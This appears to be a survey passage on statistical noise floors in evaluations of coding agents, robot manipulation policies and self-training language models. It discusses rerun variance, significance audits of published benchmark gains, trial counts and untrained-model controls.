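Repeating every condition many times is often too expensive, so some researchers rerun only the baseline and use the spread of its results as a noise floor. Hu, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (September 2026), which tested whether extra tools and written advice make coding agents cheaper without making them less successful. They estimated that three runs of every condition would cost about \$7,500, so they ran the unchanged agents three times and most modified versions once.

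| Unchanged agent | Scores on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Standard deviation | Scores on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0, 75.5, 75.5 | 0.9 | 55, 56, 52 | 2.1 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0, 71.5, 74.0 | 1.3 | 55, 49, 52 | 3.0 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 65.0, 70.5, 66.0 | 2.9 | 47, 41, 47 | 3.5 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 78.0, 71.5, 76.0 | 3.3 | 60, 64, 56 | 4.0 |

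All the Mini-SWE-Agent runs used temperature 0, which again did not prevent differences of several points.

The difference between one run of a modified agent and the average of three baseline runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{1+1/3}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. Hu and colleagues multiply this standard error by 1.645 and call a change robust if it exceeds the result, $1.90\,s$. For Claude Code on the 200 tasks, this threshold is 1.65 points.

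The rule's weakness is that it estimates $s$ from three runs. They note that this estimate has a relative standard error of about 52%, but the multiplier of 1.645 assumes that $s$ is known exactly. The correct multiplier for three runs is 2.92, which raises the threshold to $3.4\,s$. With a multiplier of 1.645, about 24% of changes with no effect would count as robust in one direction or the other, instead of the intended 10%.

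The table's estimated standard deviation for MiniMax-M3 is 3.3 points. If rollouts were independent, the true standard deviation of scores across repeated runs on 200 tasks would be at most 3.1 points at a success rate of 75%. Either chance inflated the estimate or something affected many rollouts in the same run.

Pooling the eight sets of runs gives a steadier estimate of the noise floor. Multiplying each squared standard deviation by the number of tasks gives the within-task variance, which averages about 0.11 over the eight sets, the same as the rough estimate for the 34.4% agent. This implies a standard deviation of 2.3 points on 200 tasks and 3.3 on 100. Each set has only three runs, so the differences among the eight standard deviations could all be due to chance. However, the four agents rank in the same order of consistency on both benchmarks, which would happen by chance one time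 in 24, so Claude Code may be somewhat more consistent than the others. If its true noise is instead near the average, the threshold of 1.65 points should be about 4.4.

To justify using the baseline's spread for modified agents, Hu and colleagues reran nine modified versions three times each. The standard deviations of their success rates were 0.17 to 1.33 times those of the baselines. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with three runs each, 95% of such ratios would fall between 0.16 and 6.2 even if the true noise were equal.

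The study's main results concern cost, which was much more repeatable than success. The average cost per task varied by 2% to 8% between baseline runs, while written advice from the researchers cut it by 8% to 42%. The same number of runs can therefore be enough to settle a claim about cost but not one about success.

Researchers sometimes measure a noise floor by accident. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents work together to identify rare diseases. To see what each agent contributed, its developers removed agents one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The removed agents start work only after another agent has ranked the possible diseases, so their absence can't affect the ranking, but the share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points.

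The largest change came from running the ranking agent again at temperature 0.3. Its p-value was 0.063, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that one of the agents was doing harm. In one of the six comparisons, the outcome changed for 57 patients. With that many discordant pairs, two identical systems will typically differ by about 1.2 points, and the largest of six such differences will often be near two points.

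Noise floors are higher for parts of a benchmark than for the whole. On *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimization problems, one coding agent's scores on the easy tasks had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across three runs. Evaluators need a noise floor for each category of task in which they claim a new version improves.

Rerunning an agent on the same prompt also misses variation that users will encounter. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared rerunning tool-calling models on the same prompts with rewording the prompts without changing their meaning. Depending on the model, rewording produced a typical spread 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning did, though reruns may have varied unusually little because the decoding settings were fixed. If one agent beats another by more than the rerun noise on a single wording, the result holds for that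 wording. To test whether it holds for differently worded requests, evaluators need to run both agents on the same sample of wordings.

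## Audits of published comparisons

Researchers can rerun their own checkpoints to measure a noise floor, but readers of a results table usually have only two success rates and, in some papers, the number of rollouts behind each. Several studies from 2026 examined what conclusions these numbers can support.

### What two success rates can prove

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audits claimed improvements on the LIBERO benchmark. In March 2026 alone, 79 new papers reported LIBERO results. For each new policy, the audit takes the previous best score listed in that policy's paper and tests whether the gain is statistically significant. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, cites the audit's finding that many of the gains were not significant.

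The best test would pair the two policies' results episode by episode, but papers rarely publish individual outcomes. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider every set of outcomes that could have produced the two published averages. They call a gain provably significant only if it passes a one-sided paired test at the 5% level for every such set.

For example, suppose the previous best policy scores 97% on a suite of ten tasks with 50 episodes each, or 15 failures in 500. The worst case for the new policy is failing only where the old one succeeded, because this produces the most discordant pairs. Even then, it passes if it has at least eight more successes than the old policy, a score of 98.6%. With one or two more successes, it can never pass. With three to seven more, a gain of 0.6 to 1.4 points, the result depends on which episodes each policy failed, which nobody published. The lower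 limit of three is generous, because an exact test of three discordant pairs that all favour the new policy gives a one-sided p-value of 12.5%.

By this standard, 19.8% of the claimed improvements on LIBERO and 19.7% of those on SimplerEnv were provably significant. The shares were higher on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks (53.3%), and on RoboTwin 2.0, which tests two-armed robots (73.7%). Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher shares partly to fewer published results on those two benchmarks, which leaves larger gaps between scores.

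The other four fifths of the LIBERO claims are not refuted. Some could never pass, while others might if the authors released their outcomes. The 19.8% pass rate is higher than rollout luck alone would produce. If every new policy were exactly as good as the old one, at most 5% of comparisons would pass, or about 10% of those where the new policy happened to score higher. Some of these gains therefore reflect real differences between checkpoints, unless the authors picked the best of several evaluations.

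### Two gaps on LIBERO

A full LIBERO evaluation usually has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 episodes per task, for a total of 2,000 episodes. The highest average in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* is 98.1%. Suppose a new policy scores 98.6%, and both scores come from 2,000 episodes. The policies then have 38 and 28 failures, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.981 \times 0.019 + 0.986 \times 0.014}{2000}} \approx 0.40$$

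percentage points. The half-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.3 points, so the comparison is unresolved.

An exact McNemar test on the individual outcomes would be significant if both policies failed on at least 23 of the same episodes, which would leave at most 20 discordant pairs. That much overlap is unlikely for policies that sample their actions, given how many outcomes change when the same checkpoint runs twice. Without pairing, an 80% chance of detecting a true half-point difference would require about 10,000 episodes per policy.

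Scores near the top of the scale are often close together. All six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* averaged between 96.5% and 98.1%. At these rates, two policies tested on 2,000 separate episodes each must differ by about one percentage point for the difference to be statistically significant.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *NF-VLA*. They train a robot policy with normalizing flows, a type of generative model that can compute the exact probability density of each action. The policy succeeded in 1,967 of 2,000 episodes, or 98.35%. They compare this with a reported score of 96.85% for π0.5, which would be 1,937 successes in the same number of episodes. The difference of 1.5 points is about 3.1 times its standard error of 0.48 points. It would pass the audit's test even with the least favourable set of outcomes.

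Rollout luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the better score may still not come from a better method. The comparison reused an existing π0.5 score instead of measuring it again alongside NF-VLA. When Jiang and colleagues ran the π0.5 version from LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, it succeeded in 1,951 of 2,000 episodes. Against that score, NF-VLA's lead falls to 0.8 points, or 1.8 standard errors.

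Differences in software or hardware can affect any comparison that uses a score taken from another paper. In another test by Jiang and colleagues, changing the processor changed the simulated state in all ten LIBERO tasks, even though the policy, seeds and starting conditions were the same. In five of those tasks, the camera images and the robot's actions also changed.

Training luck adds uncertainty if each score comes from one checkpoint. If each recipe's true success rate varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$ points, the standard error of the difference between recipes is $\sqrt{0.48^2 + 2\sigma_s^2}$. The 1.5-point lead is no longer significant if $\sigma_s$ is more than about 0.4 points.

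The choice of checkpoint can matter even more. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so developers can test several checkpoints on the benchmark and report the best. Jiang and colleagues did this openly with a small network that receives a task number instead of instructions. Its average over the four suites was 95.1% at the end of training and 97.6% when they picked the best checkpoint for each suite. That 2.5-point gain is larger than NF-VLA's lead over π0.5.

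Nearly all of NF-VLA's lead over π0.5 comes from the long-task suite, where it scored 97.8% against 92.4%. That difference accounts for 27 of its 30 extra successes. The other three suites combined account for only three, in 1,500 episodes. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about these checkpoints on long tasks than about LIBERO as a whole.

One of the paper's experiments avoids both the borrowed baseline and the training luck. Deng and colleagues ran the same checkpoint with and without a final step that refines its actions, and success was 1.9 points higher with the step. If each version had 2,000 episodes, that difference is almost four standard errors, which is good evidence that the refinement helps this checkpoint, though other checkpoints might gain more or less.

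### Trial counts on real robots

Evaluations on physical robots are usually much smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on vision-language-action models and similar robot policies. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals or paired tests, though one mentioned a standard error.

An evaluation can include many trials overall but few per task. The evaluation of RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, included about 6,000 trials but only about 10 to 15 per task. With 15 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, the observed gap on a task has to exceed about 36 percentage points to be statistically significant. Averages over many tasks are more precise, so the lack of confidence intervals matters more for claims about individual skills than for claims about overall success.

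*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Real-robot experiments appear in 89 of them, and 19 of those 89 never state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 trials and the median was 15. Another 24 gave only a total, which ranged from 12 to 750.

With 20 trials each, even 14 successes against 10 is a gap of only 1.3 standard errors. About two thirds of papers since 2025 state a trial count, up from three fifths before, but the counts have not grown.

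The papers also define success differently. One counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. For one method in the survey, switching between two sets of thresholds changed the success rate of the same rollouts by nearly 20 percentage points. A researcher who copies a baseline score from another paper may therefore be comparing scores based on different definitions of success, and running more rollouts would not reveal the mismatch.

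PhAIL shows that the choice of summary statistic can affect a ranking as much as the definition of success. Arkhangelskiy tested four policies that move objects between bins and recorded how long each placement took. GR00T completed the largest share of placements within 30 seconds (51%, against 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT). But π0.5 had the highest average speed relative to a human operator, and ACT was the most likely to beat the human on a single placement.

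Completion times contain more information than whether a policy succeeded before a deadline. With at most 30 episodes per policy and object, a test comparing the whole distributions of times distinguished ACT from each of the two leading policies in over 80% of simulated repeats. Tests of success within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach that rate. The repeats resampled the original episodes, which treats the observed differences as real and probably overstates the power of the tests. A significant result means only that the distributions differ. ACT, for example, was more often very fast but slower on average.

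### A larger trial with blind operators

Toyota Research Institute's 2025 paper *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* is the main exception in both reviews. The researchers compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task. They ran 50 real and 200 simulated rollouts for each policy, task and condition. At each starting layout they tested the policies in random order, and the operators did not know which policy was running.

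The team used Barnard's test for success rates and a t-test for partial-credit scores, and corrected for the number of comparisons. On the main question, the trials showed that pretrained policies succeeded more often, were more robust to changed conditions, and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed.

Differences on single tasks remain harder to detect. When success rates are near 50%, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 28 percentage points with 50 rollouts per policy and about 14 points with 200. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises both thresholds. Partial-credit scores can resolve some comparisons that are inconclusive on success rates alone, as the N-SCORE reanalysis of such trials showed.

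The study analysed almost 2,000 real rollouts from nine robot stations. Its researchers warn of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise" (quoted by Abuelsamen).

### A do-nothing control for self-improvement

Some language models train on their own answers, and researchers judge the result by counting the problems the model starts solving and those it stops solving. These counts have the same weakness as the rescue rates of robot correctors, because an unchanged model's results also change in both directions when it is run again. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Phantom Gains* by evaluating an untrained copy of the language model Qwen3-8B in the same way as the trained versions.

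The comparison covered three ways of choosing training examples. STaR keeps the model's own solutions if they reach the correct answer. Majority voting keeps the solutions that reach the model's most common answer. Distillation uses solutions from a stronger model and serves as a case where real improvement is likely.

One published measure counts a problem as newly reachable if the model failed all its attempts before training and succeeded at least once afterwards. When two sets of 128 attempts from the same untrained model were compared, 7 of 25 competition problems counted as newly reachable. This can happen by chance when the true success rate is low. At a rate of 0.5%, for example, the model fails all 128 attempts with probability $0.995^{128} \approx 53\%$, and it has a 47% chance of at least one success in a second set of 128.

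Xu and colleagues first tried requiring two successes, which removed all seven false gains. But every experiment had begun by testing the untrained model, so they could compare each of these eleven evaluations with every other. Over these 110 comparisons, requiring two successes gave a false-gain rate of 5.8%. Majority voting gave a rate of 4.8%, so it showed no improvement beyond noise.

The table lists the results that changed after better checks.

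| Apparent result | Weakness | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained model lost 9 problems and gained 6 | One answer per problem | It lost 1 and gained 0 with 128 answers per problem |
| Majority voting made 14% of unsolved problems reachable | One lucky success was enough | The untrained model averaged 18% |
| Distillation destroyed the most skills | A length limit cut off its longer answers | The share of answers cut off had risen from 17% to 65% |
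| Majority voting lost fewer problems per gain than STaR | One training seed | Two further seeds reversed the order |
| Self-training lowered refusals of harmful requests by 10 points | Ten test prompts | The drop disappeared with 50 prompts |
| Requiring two successes removed all false gains | One comparison of the untrained model | The false-gain rate was 5.8% over 110 comparisons |

Xu and colleagues describe seven failures and write that each one reversed a finding, which is a slight overstatement. In the seventh, a pilot on 112 problems found no difference between STaR and majority voting. The pilot was too small to support that conclusion, but their larger single-seed comparison also found no significant difference (p = 0.41).

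To replace the thresholds, they pooled the eleven untrained evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested each problem against it, correcting for the number of problems. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and tested it as if it were a trained model, the test found no gains. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, the test found gains on 8 to 11 after distillation, depending on the seed, and on none to two after the self-training methods. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference was not significant.

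Comparison with the control also confirmed that some losses were real. On a set of 1,163 problems chosen to make changes visible, STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model no longer solved 106 problems that it had solved before, compared with a median of 8 for an untrained model tested equally often. The evidence covers one model and three short rounds of training, so longer self-training could have different effects.

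Any study with several conditions can get this control with almost no extra work, because each condition starts from the same untrained model. But a few reruns may not be enough. With only four of the eleven evaluations, the estimated false-gain rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used.

### Selection, dependence and null results

An audit's percentages apply only to the papers selected for it. Arkhangelskiy's 13 papers are well-known robot-learning work, not a random sample, and the review appears in a paper that promotes a different method of evaluation. Abuelsamen's counts of reported details are lower bounds, because any detail the survey missed is counted as unreported. The Atari 100k reanalysis used 100 new training runs per game, whereas the robot audits relied mostly on published information.

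Researchers seldom publish a method that scored below its baseline, so luck is more likely to have raised published gains than lowered them. A new test would therefore tend to find smaller gains, as when the robot corrector's effect fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points. An audit that only checks significance doesn't correct for this bias.

Most of the calculations also treat rollouts as independent. Gao and colleagues point out that robot trials can be correlated through shared setups and operators, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Running several episodes from the same start can have the same effect. In one SimplerEnv experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran 288 episodes per policy, 12 from each of 24 starts, and computed intervals as if all 288 were independent. If the intraclass correlation among episodes from the same start were 0.5, intervals for performance on new starts of the same kind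 should be about 2.5 times as wide.

A non-significant result can mean very different things depending on its confidence interval. When Jiang and colleagues replaced LIBERO's fixed starts with new ones from the same generator, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.55% to 97.41%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.7 to 0.8 points, so a drop of more than a point is unlikely. The refusal test in *Phantom Gains* also found no consistent change, but it could not rule out a change of up to about 11 points, which could matter greatly for safety.
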